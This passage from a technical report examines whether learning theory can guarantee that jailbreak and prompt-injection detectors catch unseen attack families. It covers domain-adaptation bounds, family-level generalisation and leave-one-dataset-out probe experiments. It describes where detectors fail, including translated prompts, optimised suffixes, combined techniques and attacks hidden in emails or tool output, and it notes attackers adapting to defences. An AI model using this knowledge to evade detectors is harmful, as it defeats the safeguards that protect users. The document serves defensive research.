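The proof constructs two possible worlds in which the algorithm receives the same labelled old prompts and the same unlabelled new ones. Suppose all the new prompts are in Zulu, and none of the old ones are. In one world the new prompts are all attacks, and in the other they are all benign. If the algorithm returns a detector that flags 30% of the Zulu prompts, its error on them is 70% in the first world and 30% in the second. Whatever share it flags, the two errors add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The covariate shift assumption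 holds in both worlds because no prompt occurs in both the old and new distributions. The joint error is also zero in both, provided the class contains, for each world, a detector that classifies the old and new prompts correctly.

The 2010 theorem guarantees that a small divergence and a small joint error are enough when both hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift cannot replace either condition and is unnecessary when both are met. This matters for jailbreaks because covariate shift normally holds for a new attack family, which makes it the easiest of the three assumptions to defend.

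The theorems rule out a guarantee based only on the old labels and the unlabelled new prompts. A developer may well know more than this, for example that a sudden burst of prompts in an odd format is unlikely to be benign.

### Reweighting the old examples

A common response to covariate shift is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new prompts. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh suggested choosing the weights that minimise the discrepancy distance. Whether this helps depends on labels the developer does not have.

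Ben-David, Luu and colleagues demonstrate this with a pair of examples, given here with specific numbers. Old prompts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those below 0.85 are attacks, those from 0.85 to 0.95 are benign, and those above 0.95 are attacks. Each detector flags every prompt below some threshold. The best threshold for the old prompts is 0.85, which misses only the attacks in the top 5%. The new prompts all have scores above 0.95.

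| New prompts | Error with ordinary training | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 100% | 0% |
| All benign | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting puts all the weight on old prompts that score above 0.95, which are attacks, so it moves the threshold to 1. This threshold is ideal if the new prompts are attacks and disastrous if they are benign, but the developer sees the same data in both cases. Both are consistent with covariate shift if the old and new scores are interleaved, as in the odd-and-even example, even though the benign case looks like a change in the labelling rule.

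In the second case, reweighting reduces the divergence almost to zero but raises the joint error from 5% to 100%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that minimising the discrepancy can increase $\lambda$ by an arbitrary amount, and that the developer cannot observe the increase.

An alternative is to weight by the density ratio, as in classical importance sampling. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), these estimates have a large variance, and the method does not apply if the old distribution fails to cover the new one. For example, if the old data contains English prompts but no Zulu ones, reweighting the English prompts cannot make up for the missing Zulu prompts.

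Developers can also train a network's internal features so that old and new prompts look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which this succeeds and the classifier has low error on the old domain but still fails on the new one. For instance, the features might place new attacks where old benign prompts used to be, and new benign prompts where old attacks used to be. The divergence is then zero, but the classifier mislabels every new prompt.

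### Computing the bounds for neural networks

For years, researchers used bounds of this type to motivate algorithms without calculating the bounds themselves. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviewed 25 such bounds. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term, often a form of $\lambda$, that could not be estimated without new labels.

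They then computed four bounds on two image tasks. One was to classify handwritten digits, some plain and some blended with photographs. The other was to identify chest X-rays with no abnormal finding, using images from two collections. They trained three kinds of network, including a version of ResNet50.

Breitholtz and Johansson deliberately chose favourable conditions. The labelling rule stayed the same, every kind of new image also occurred among the old ones, and no image was more than about 11 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. They also treated the density ratios as known exactly.

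Even so, all four bounds were above 1 at first. The main cause was the ordinary generalisation penalty, which domain shift increased in some of the bounds. The bound based on importance weighting, for example, multiplies the penalty by the largest density ratio, so a ratio of 11 would turn a penalty of 3 points into one of 33 points.

*Data-dependent priors*, a refinement of the PAC-Bayes method, greatly improved the bounds. The researchers trained each network for one epoch on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the centre of the prior, and computed the bound on the rest. The final weights were much closer to this prior than to one chosen without data, so the penalty was smaller. The tightest bound overall relied on new labels. The tightest bound that a developer could compute without them used importance weighting, and it was nearly as tight.

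This result does not carry over to an unseen attack family. Importance weighting worked because the new images overlapped with the old ones, but the density ratio is infinite for prompts that had zero probability in the training distribution. The guarantee also applies to networks drawn at random from a distribution, not to one particular network.

### Later attempts

The bound is loose partly because it covers every pair of detectors, while the developer cares about only one detector. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keep the trained classifier fixed and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on old data and disagree with it on new data. Their bound on the classifier's new error is its old error, plus the critic's disagreement rate on new data, minus the critic's disagreement rate on old data, plus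 a margin for sampling error. Because one critic's disagreements can be measured directly on held-out data, the margin is only 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 old and 10,000 new examples.

The method replaces $\lambda$ with the assumption that the critic disagrees with the classifier at least as badly as the true labels do. Nobody can check this in advance without new labels, but it held up well in tests on 11 image benchmarks. For networks not trained to make the domains look alike, one version of the bound was never below the true error and was off by 28 points on average. A tighter version held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points. The estimates from four earlier methods were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. For networks trained to make the domains look alike, the tighter version held in only 75% of cases.

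Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption partly on the grounds that nobody chooses the new distribution to defeat the classifier, but jailbreak authors often write prompts specifically to defeat the detector. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on images altered to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible, and warned that its assumptions may not always hold. Even on ordinary shifts, the bounds failed more often than the chosen $\delta$ allowed when $\delta$ was small. They also found and corrected a flaw in how earlier work trained the critic, but the flaw only affects problems with more than two labels, so the correction makes no difference to a detector that labels prompts as attacks or benign.

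*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a method that tests unlabelled new data and guarantees a low error only if the data pass, rather than producing a number for every shift. The test must usually accept data whose distribution has not changed, but it may reject any other data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues developed efficient tests of this kind. For classifiers whose positive region is an intersection of half-spaces, and old data that follow a normal distribution, their test checks whether too many new points lie near the classifier's boundary. If such a test rejected a jailbreak detector's new data, the developer would know that the guarantee no longer applied, but not how many attacks the detector was missing.

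These tests don't eliminate the joint error $\lambda$ when the labels are noisy or no classifier in the class fits them perfectly. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and guarantees an error of at most $\lambda$ plus the lowest achievable error on the old data, plus a small margin. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* removes the second term but keeps $\lambda$, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Its method looks for a detector that disagrees with each $f$ in the class on new prompts no more often than $f$ errs on old ones, plus a small margin. Applying this condition to $f^*$ bounds the detector's error by $\lambda$ plus the margin. In the Zulu example no such detector exists, because $f_0$ and $f_1$ both have zero error on the old prompts and no detector can agree with both on the new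 ones.

### Using a few labelled examples

Once the developer has some labelled prompts from the new family, the theory can help explain why a detector failed. The developer can train a new detector of the same type on old and new examples together, then test it on reserved prompts from each. The sum of its two error rates is an estimated upper limit on $\lambda$. If the sum is low, a detector of this type can handle both old and new attacks, but the old examples did not single it out, so more varied training data should help. If every such attempt gives a high sum, probably no detector of this type handles both well, and the developer may need different features or a more flexible detector.

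The 2010 paper also gives a rule for combining a small new sample with a large old one. The developer minimises

$$\alpha\,\hat L_{\text{new}}(f)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat L_{\text{old}}(f),$$

where the two terms are the training errors on the new and old examples. A larger $\alpha$ makes the training data more relevant but relies more heavily on a small sample. The best value depends on $h$ and on $A$, the sum of half the divergence, its estimation term and $\lambda$. Once the number of new examples reaches $h/A^2$, the rule sets $\alpha=1$ and ignores the old data, however plentiful they are.

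For a probe with $h=4{,}097$, 100,000 old examples and $A=0.9$, the formula gives the following weights.

| Labelled new examples | Best $\alpha$ | Weight of one new example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.5 old examples |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 6.2 old examples |
| 4,000 | 38% | 15 old examples |
| 5,058 or more | 100% | Old examples ignored |

These figures come from minimising a simplified upper bound, without its constants and logarithms, so they are only a starting point. The approach worked reasonably well on the Amazon reviews. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on reviews of one type of product and some reviews of clothing, then tested them on clothing. The bound was too loose to predict the error rate, but training on products more distant from clothing led to higher errors, and the $\alpha$ that minimised the bound also gave a low test error.

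This retraining helps only after the developer has found and labelled some of the new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed jailbreak detector eventually became ineffective as attacks changed, and that even a continually retrained one would do poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared.

The rule also minimises error only on the new distribution, $D'$. If $D'$ contains only the new family and benign prompts, ignoring the old data could produce a detector that no longer catches the old attacks. A developer who expects both old and new attacks should define $D'$ as the mixture they expect in future. If the new family makes up a tenth of that mixture and the rest is unchanged, $A$ could be as low as about 0.1, and the old examples would remain useful until the developer had about 410,000 labelled prompts from the mixture.

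## What if attack families are themselves treated as random draws?

The divergence bounds require prompts from the new family, which do not exist when a developer most wants a prediction. Research on *domain generalisation* avoids this requirement by assuming that the old families and the new one are all random draws from the same source. VC-style bounds then cover unseen families, but the sample size that matters is the number of families, not the number of prompts. Jailbreak collections typically contain a few dozen families at most, while useful bounds for a trained detector can require thousands.

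### Drawing families, then prompts

Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed the underlying model in 2011. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) describe the medical problem that motivated it in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* Each patient's cells have their own distribution of measurements, and a classifier trained on some patients has to recognise cells such as lymphocytes in a new patient.

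For jailbreaks, a meta-distribution $\mathcal E$ produces attack families at random, and each family then produces labelled prompts, some of them attacks and some benign. The error rate therefore counts both missed attacks and false alarms. The quantity of interest is $L_{\mathcal E}(f)$, the error of detector $f$ averaged over the families that $\mathcal E$ might produce.

Under this model, the "identically distributed" condition applies to families instead of individual prompts. The prompts in a new family differ from those in the old ones, but the new family is drawn from the same distribution as the old families. For instance, each training family was as likely to consist of attacks translated into Zulu as the next family is. Such attacks may still be missing from the training set by chance. If 5% of families involve translation into a rare language, a random set of 17 families includes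 none of them 42% of the time.

Testing more prompts from each family does not make up for having too few families. Suppose a detector's error varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Its average error over 17 random families then has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{17}$, or about 7 points, even if the developer knows the error on each family exactly.

### A bound with two sample sizes

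Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved a bound for this model. Suppose a developer has $n$ families with $m$ prompts from each. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every detector in the class satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal E}(f)\le L_S(f)+2\mathcal R_{mn}+2\mathcal R_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L_S(f)$ is the training error, averaged over the families. $\mathcal R_{mn}$ is the Rademacher complexity measured on all $mn$ prompts, and $\mathcal R_n$ is the same quantity measured on one prompt from each family. Two of the four penalty terms therefore shrink as the developer collects more prompts of any kind, while the other two shrink only with more families.

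The proof repeats the ghost-sample argument at the level of families. One part compares the training prompts with further prompts from the same $n$ families. This requires the prompts to be independent, but they need not be identically distributed. The other part introduces a hypothetical second set of $n$ families and swaps whole families at random between the real set and the hypothetical one. The swaps leave all the probabilities unchanged because both sets come from the same meta-distribution $\mathcal E$.

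The numbers are discouraging. Leaving one of Fomin's 18 datasets out leaves 17 for training, which we can treat as 17 families. At 95% confidence $\delta=0.025$, so the family-level sampling term is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2\times17}}\approx1.08.$$

The family-level term alone makes the bound vacuous. If the 17 datasets contain 104,634 prompts in total, the matching term for prompts is only 0.014. The family-level term drops below 1 at 20 families and reaches 0.1 at about 2,000 families.

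The complexity term $2\mathcal R_n$ is added to that. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can normally produce every labelling of 17 prompts, so it can match any sequence of coin tosses, and $2\mathcal R_n$ takes its maximum value of 1. The total penalty with 17 families is above 2.

A wide margin would help, as it does with a single distribution. If we use the large-margin version of the training error, the term $2\mathcal R_n$ is at most $2R/(\rho\sqrt n)$ for a margin of $\rho$. This bound falls to 0.1 at 1,600 families if the margin is half of $R$, and at 40,000 if it is a tenth of $R$.

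### From the average family to a particular one

Because a low average can hide a family that the detector misses, Li and colleagues convert a limit $A$ on the average error into one that holds for a single new family with probability $1-\kappa$, apart from the chance that $A$ itself is wrong:

$$L_p(f)\le A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}A}.$$

If the average error is at most 1%, the error on a new family has a 95% chance of being at most 45%.

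Markov's inequality is simpler and gives a lower limit whenever the formula above gives one below 1. A non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\kappa$ times its average with probability at most $\kappa$, so the new family's error is at most $A/\kappa$ with probability at least $1-\kappa$. In the same example, this limit is 20%.

### Stronger regularisation and held-out families

Li and colleagues used their bound to argue for a trade-off between training error and complexity, much as Vapnik used SRM. They did not calculate it for a real classifier. Because the penalty is larger for new families than for new prompts from old families, the best classifier for new families should be simpler than the best one for new prompts from old families. They recommend regularising more strongly than same-source performance would suggest, and choosing the strength by testing on whole domains left out of training.

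They tested the advice on six collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained linear support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a penalty on the size of the weights, mostly on features from pretrained vision networks. One version chose the strength of the penalty using held-out images from the training domains, and the other used held-out domains.

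The second method selected stronger regularisation in all 11 comparisons. It was more accurate on new domains in eight of them and within 0.2 percentage points of the first method in the other three. The largest gain came on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from different locations, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. On another collection, VLCS, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

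Li and colleagues also compared eight training methods for two-layer networks, seven of them designed to improve performance on new domains. The results were consistent with a trade-off between complexity and fit. Ordinary training stopped at different points produced a range of accuracy similar to that of the specialised methods.

These experiments used images, so they do not show how much a jailbreak detector would gain. But the advice is easy to follow. A developer with 12 families can train on 11, test on the twelfth, repeat until each family has been held out once, and pick the weight decay with the best average result. As with SRM on handwritten digits, a loose bound can still help a developer choose a better classifier.

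### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues set a stricter goal than low average error across families. They want a detector whose error is at most a threshold $\tau$ on all but a small share of families, and they ask how many families a developer must see to find one.

Their answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which applies the idea of shattering to families instead of prompts. Given a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$, a class of detectors shatters a set of families if, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some detector in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every family in one group and above $\tau$ on every family in the other. With $\tau=30\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, for example, the detector must have an error below 20% on every family in one group and above 30% on every family in the other. The dimension, $g$, is the size of the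 largest set the class can shatter.

For example, suppose prompts have 4,096 possible features, and each detector flags any prompt with a feature on its list. Suppose also that there are 4,096 attack families, each with one feature unique to it, that benign prompts have none of these features, and that detectors are tested on each family with an equal mix of attacks and benign prompts. A detector has an error rate of zero on the families whose features are on its list and 50% on the others. Since a list can contain any combination of features, the class of detectors shatters all 4,096 families, so success on some families implies nothing about the rest. If all the families instead had the same single feature, every detector would do equally well on all of them, and the dimension would be 1.

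Ordinary training can fail at this goal because it minimises the error on the pooled data. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier that errs 30% of the time on every domain with one that makes no errors on half the domains and errs 50% of the time on the other half. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it does no better than guessing on half the domains. They propose *min-max training*, which picks the classifier with the lowest error on its worst training domain, in this case the first.

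Min-max training comes with a guarantee if some detector in the class has an error comfortably below $\tau-\alpha$ on every family the meta-distribution can produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of families on which the trained detector's error exceeds $\tau$ is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{g\ln^2 n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The condition is similar to requiring a low joint error $\lambda$, but for all families at once. If no detector of the chosen type can handle both role-play and optimised suffixes, collecting more families will not produce one.

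### How many families are necessary?

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For any training method, there are meta-distributions on which it cannot reliably get the share of failing families below about $g/(16n)$, so getting that share down to 5% can take at least $1.25g$ families. The bound applies to a somewhat lower error threshold, about 22% in the example, and requires adding a few families to the original set.

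The lower bound needs those extra families because a developer sometimes knows the answer without any data. In the example with 4,096 features, a developer who knew that every feature indicated an attack could put them all on the list. The extra families have reversed labels, so that a feature indicates a benign prompt. The developer then has to see a family to learn which version is real, as in the Zulu example. For 4,096 such features, this takes at least 5,120 families.

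Dwork and colleagues show that the dimension is at most a constant times $h\log(1/\alpha)$, where $h$ is the VC dimension, and that some classes reach this limit. To see why the limit holds, suppose a class shatters $k$ families. It must then contain $2^k$ detectors, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ on at least one family. A sample of about $k/\alpha^2$ prompts from each family is enough to tell all these detectors apart by their labels. But the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings, and therefore $k$.

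Therefore, any class with finite VC dimension can, in principle, learn to handle unseen families. This is the most positive result in VC theory for predicting performance on new families, but it requires that families are drawn at random, that a detector exists that works on all of them, and that the margin $\alpha$ is greater than zero.

A related result shows why the margin matters. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) studied classifiers that may return more than one label, as a detector might when it is unsure. They counted a classifier as failing on a domain if it left out the correct label too often for any class, with no margin between passing and failing. They proved that the corresponding dimension is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features, so no number of training domains guarantees that performance on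 them matches performance on new ones.

The dimension becomes finite again if the domains are similar enough. Tsibulsky and colleagues assume that the examples with each label follow a normal distribution whose shape is the same in every domain, though its centre and scale can vary. The number of domains needed is then proportional to the number of features. With 4,096 features, two labels and a 5% limit on failing domains, their formula gives about 6.6 million domains, before multiplying by a constant that they don't specify.

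Dwork and colleagues give a more general condition. Suppose there are $N$ representative families, and each other family can be matched to one of them so that any detector with an error of at most $\tau$ on either family has errors on the two that differ by at most $\alpha/2$. Then $g$ is at most $N$. If the seven mechanisms identified by Giarrusso and colleagues were representative in this sense, $g$ would be at most 7, however many attack tools existed. With $\alpha=10\%$, though, every reasonably good detector would need to have error rates within 10 percentage points of each other on any two attack tools that use the same mechanism.

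Even with $g=7$, the theory gives only a rough idea of how many families a developer needs. For a 5% share of failing families, the lower bound is 9 families and the upper bound is about 12,500 if we set its unspecified constant to 1. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that $g$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

### Testing a finished detector on fresh families

A much smaller number of families is enough if the developer only wants to test a detector that is already fixed. Suppose it would fail on a share $q$ of all families. The probability that it passes on $k$ families drawn independently at random is $(1-q)^k$. If it does pass on all $k$, then with 95% confidence

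$$q\le1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

If a detector passes on all 12 families tested, the 95% upper limit on $q$, its chance of failing on a newly drawn family, is 22%. Any larger $q$ would have given it less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 families with no failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. This is Langford's test-set bound for a detector with no failures, applied to families instead of prompts. One failure among the 12 would raise the limit to 34%.

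The developer can choose any definition of passing, as long as they choose it before the test. One convenient definition is catching at least 90 of 100 prompts sampled from the family. The bound then limits the probability that the detector fails the same test on another random family, so the developer doesn't have to correct separately for sampling only 100 prompts.

The table compares this limit with two others at 95% confidence. The second column contains only the family-level sampling term from Li and colleagues' bound, without the complexity terms. The third applies the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to the average error of a fixed detector.

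| Families | Sampling term for a trained detector | Margin on average error, fixed detector | Failing share, fixed detector that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 points | 35 points | at most 22% |
| 17 | 108 points | 30 points | at most 16% |
| 35 | 75 points | 21 points | at most 8% |
| 59 | 58 points | 16 points | at most 5% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 3 points | at most 0.15% |

Fifty-nine fresh families is still a lot. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) assembled 35 attack methods for *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a large collection for the field. A developer would have to keep all 35 out of training to get a limit of 8%.

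Cross-validation does not solve this problem. With 12 families, the developer trains 12 detectors, each on 11 families, and tests each one on the family left out. The developer then typically deploys a thirteenth detector, trained on all 12 families, which has not been tested on any unseen family. Each of the other detectors has passed at most one test, which only limits the share of families it fails on to 95%. We also cannot multiply the probabilities across the 12 tests, because the detectors are different and any two of them share 10 of their 11 training families.

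If the families are random draws, the average result across the folds is still an unbiased estimate of how well a detector trained on 11 random families does on another one, but the margins in the table don't apply to it. The estimate also becomes too optimistic if the developer used the same folds to choose the weight decay, as Li and colleagues recommend. A developer with enough families can use some for training and cross-validation and reserve the rest for a single final test.

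### Are attack families random draws?

All these results assume that families are independent draws from one fixed meta-distribution. There are good reasons to doubt this.

People invent new attacks partly because the old ones stop working. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes this happening in 2023, when the successful jailbreaks changed as companies trained their models against known ones. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A fixed meta-distribution would also produce families that were absent in the first month, so the rise alone does not refute the random-draw model. The reason the jailbreaks changed is a bigger problem for the model. If a new family exists because a defence stopped an earlier one, the two are not independent, and future families may differ systematically from those already collected.

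Attackers also copy one another. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced groups of similar jailbreak prompts across online platforms. The prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One prompt was first seen on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants of it began to appear on other forums and Discord channels about a month later. *JailbreaksOverTime* found the phrase "if you have understood" near the end of many popular jailbreaks and used phrases like it to search for others.

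The design effect roughly estimates how much copying reduces the information in a collection. Suppose 35 families fall into seven groups of five, and the detector's results on two families in the same group have a correlation of 0.5. The 35 families give about as much information as 12 independent ones. For a detector that passed every test, the upper limit on the failing share would rise from 8% to roughly 23%.

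The collections may also leave out some families. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Researchers who build datasets from public prompts and published papers tend to miss such attacks, so a detector could pass tests on 59 public families and still fail on most private ones.

Finally, researchers decide what counts as a family. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has only four classes. Three correspond to different weaknesses left by a model's training, and the fourth contains attacks that combine techniques from at least two of them. A developer whose detector passed on 35 attack methods could claim a limit of 8% by counting each method as a draw. Grouping the same methods into these four classes and counting each class as one draw would raise the limit to 53%. The detector and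 its test results would be the same, and the theory does not determine which count is right.

### Do new jailbreaks reuse old techniques?

The random-draw model would be more plausible if new attacks were mostly new combinations of old techniques. The pool of techniques would then be fairly stable, and a detector that recognised the techniques might recognise many of their combinations.

Combined attacks are common. Most of the conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected used more than one technique, and the 2025 taxonomy has a class for mixed attacks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) includes a particularly effective attack from 2024 that combines three familiar elements: a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse, and a suffix found by random search. None of this establishes what proportion of new families are recombinations, or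 how often detectors catch them.

Ball and colleagues also found that dissimilar attacks have similar effects inside a model. For each type of jailbreak, they compared the model's activations on the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and called the average difference a jailbreak vector. In the four models they studied most closely, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

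They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it responded to successful jailbreaks of other types. The attacks succeeded much less often, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had a considerably smaller effect. The method even worked between readable jailbreaks and unreadable optimised suffixes. If most attacks shift a model's activations in a common direction, a probe may be able to detect that shift in a new family.

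Kirch and colleagues had less encouraging results. They trained probes on five models to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed. On new attempts using familiar methods, accuracy was at least 70% for every model and above 80% for three of them. They then left each of the ten most successful attack methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than random guessing, though it was consistently higher for a Mistral model. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

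The two findings can both be true, because the experiments measured different things. All of Kirch and colleagues' prompts were attack attempts, so a direction shared by every attack would not have helped their probes separate successes from failures. It could still help a detector separate attacks from benign prompts. But Ball and colleagues measured each shift by comparing a jailbreak with the same request in plain form. A detector receives only the finished prompt, and ordinary variation among benign prompts could hide the shift. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore gives some reason to expect transfer, but neither experiment measured how well a detector would perform.

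A developer can make the random-draw assumption true for attacks that combine known techniques by drawing the combinations at random. Thirty-five techniques give 595 possible pairs. If the developer freezes the detector, draws 59 pairs at random and it passes on all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 5% of the 595. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts and a random search that assembled attacks from the same pool of techniques exposed largely the same weak points in models, though the experts' attacks succeeded more often. Testing random pairs may therefore be a reasonable way to find a detector's weaknesses, but real attackers may favour the pairs it misses, in which case it could fail on far more than 5% of their attacks. The guarantee also does not cover techniques outside the original 35.

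## What happens when detectors are tested on attacks left out of training?

Detectors usually do worse on attacks left out of training than on new prompts from familiar sources. The drop in the share of attacks caught ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, and a detector's VC dimension and training error are poor predictors of how large the drop will be.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

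Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes a whole dataset from training, along with its typical wording, formatting and subject matter, then tests the detector on it. Fomin did this with the 18 datasets described earlier. Two of the datasets share a system prompt and contain attempts to extract a password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds of training and testing.

The table compares LODO with five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset supplies prompts for both training and testing. Each row is a linear probe on a different language model.

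| Language model | Cross-validated AUROC | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes look equally good under cross-validation but differ by up to nine points under LODO. Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUROC of 0.910, no better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The LODO figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.3 from one probe may not be equivalent to 0.3 from another, so part of the drop may come from mismatched scales rather than worse ranking within each dataset.

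Results on individual datasets vary far more than these averages. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified 99.6% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, but 42.8% in HarmBench, the set of 400 harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

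InjecAgent contains no benign prompts, so a probe that flags everything in its unusual format would score 100%. Six of the datasets consist entirely of attacks and have the same problem, and five others are entirely benign. But the drop also appears on datasets that contain both classes. On five of these, excluding BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are attacks, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower under LODO than under cross-validation.

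Small design choices also affect how well detectors catch unseen attacks. Fomin normally read the activations at the end of the user's message. Reading them four tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, raised the TPR on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. The same change lowered the TPR on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, from 71% to 29%. A developer without examples of the new attacks could not know which position to choose.

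### Bounds and measured errors

When HarmBench was left out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe missed 57% of it. Vapnik's bound for this probe is the training error plus 44 percentage points. Fomin does not report the training error, but it would have to be above 13% for the bound to reach 57%. The probe's error on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on was about 2%, so the measured error on HarmBench is almost certainly above the bound.

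The 57% miss rate on HarmBench does not contradict the theorem, which covers only new prompts from the training distribution. The failure is also less dramatic than it first appears, because HarmBench contains only attacks, while the bound applies to a mixture of attacks and benign prompts. If HarmBench requests replaced every attack in the full collection, missing 57% of them would add about 27 points to the overall error, which is within the 44 points the bound allows. The separate bound on attacks allows the TPR to fall by 59 points, and the HarmBench result is within that limit too. At the later token position, the miss rate is only 35%.

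None of the other 16 datasets clearly exceeds Vapnik's bound, but the bound is so loose that it can hold by accident even when its main assumption fails.

Test-set bounds are much tighter and fail much more clearly. For the six datasets with official test sets, the table shows the upper limit on error from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, at 95% confidence, alongside the error when Fomin left that dataset out of training.

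| Dataset | Test error, dataset in training | Upper limit on true error | Error, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 0.5% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 5.5% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Qualifire | 4.2% | 5.9% | 22.2% |
| Enron | 0.8% | 2.7% | 17.4% |
| SafeGuard | 2.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Deepset | 19.8% | 31.2% | 22.3% |

In four of the six cases, the error on the left-out dataset is well above the limit. It is more than four times the limit for Jayavibhav, a mixture of jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and benign prompts, and about 17 times the limit for Mosscap, the main password dataset. Leaving out Mosscap is close to a true test on a new attack family, because the merged password datasets are the only ones in the collection devoted to extracting secrets.

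The last two columns come from different samples. Fomin measured the test error on each official test set and the LODO error on a separate pool, capped at 10,000 prompts for most datasets. Differences between samples from the same source could explain a gap of a point or two, but hardly one of 24 points.

The probe's results on SafeGuard and Deepset stayed within their limits for different reasons. The probe did almost as well on SafeGuard without training on it as with it, which suggests that the other datasets contain similar prompts. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its limit is loose, and the probe did poorly on it even when trained on Deepset.

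Li and colleagues' bound covers new datasets if we treat datasets as random draws, but with only 17 of them it is vacuous. The LODO results give a more useful estimate. Error on the 17 left-out datasets averages 19.4%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A developer facing an 18th dataset could use 19% as a rough guess, but an error of 2% or 50% would not be surprising.

### Why the probes lost accuracy

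One possible cause is the shortcut described earlier, in which a probe learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Datasets are even easier to identify from sparse features than from ordinary activations. A classifier using sparse features identified the correct dataset out of 18 with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

Fomin looked for such shortcuts by checking how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. Among the 50 sparse features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed sign when one dataset was left out. On Gemma-3-27B there were 22. But removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop.

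A second experiment removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, then retrained the probe. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. Overall accuracy should have improved if the removed directions carried only information about the source, so some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks.

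None of the other standard remedies for distribution shift closed the gap.

| Change to training | Change in LODO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 points |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 points |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 points |
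| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |

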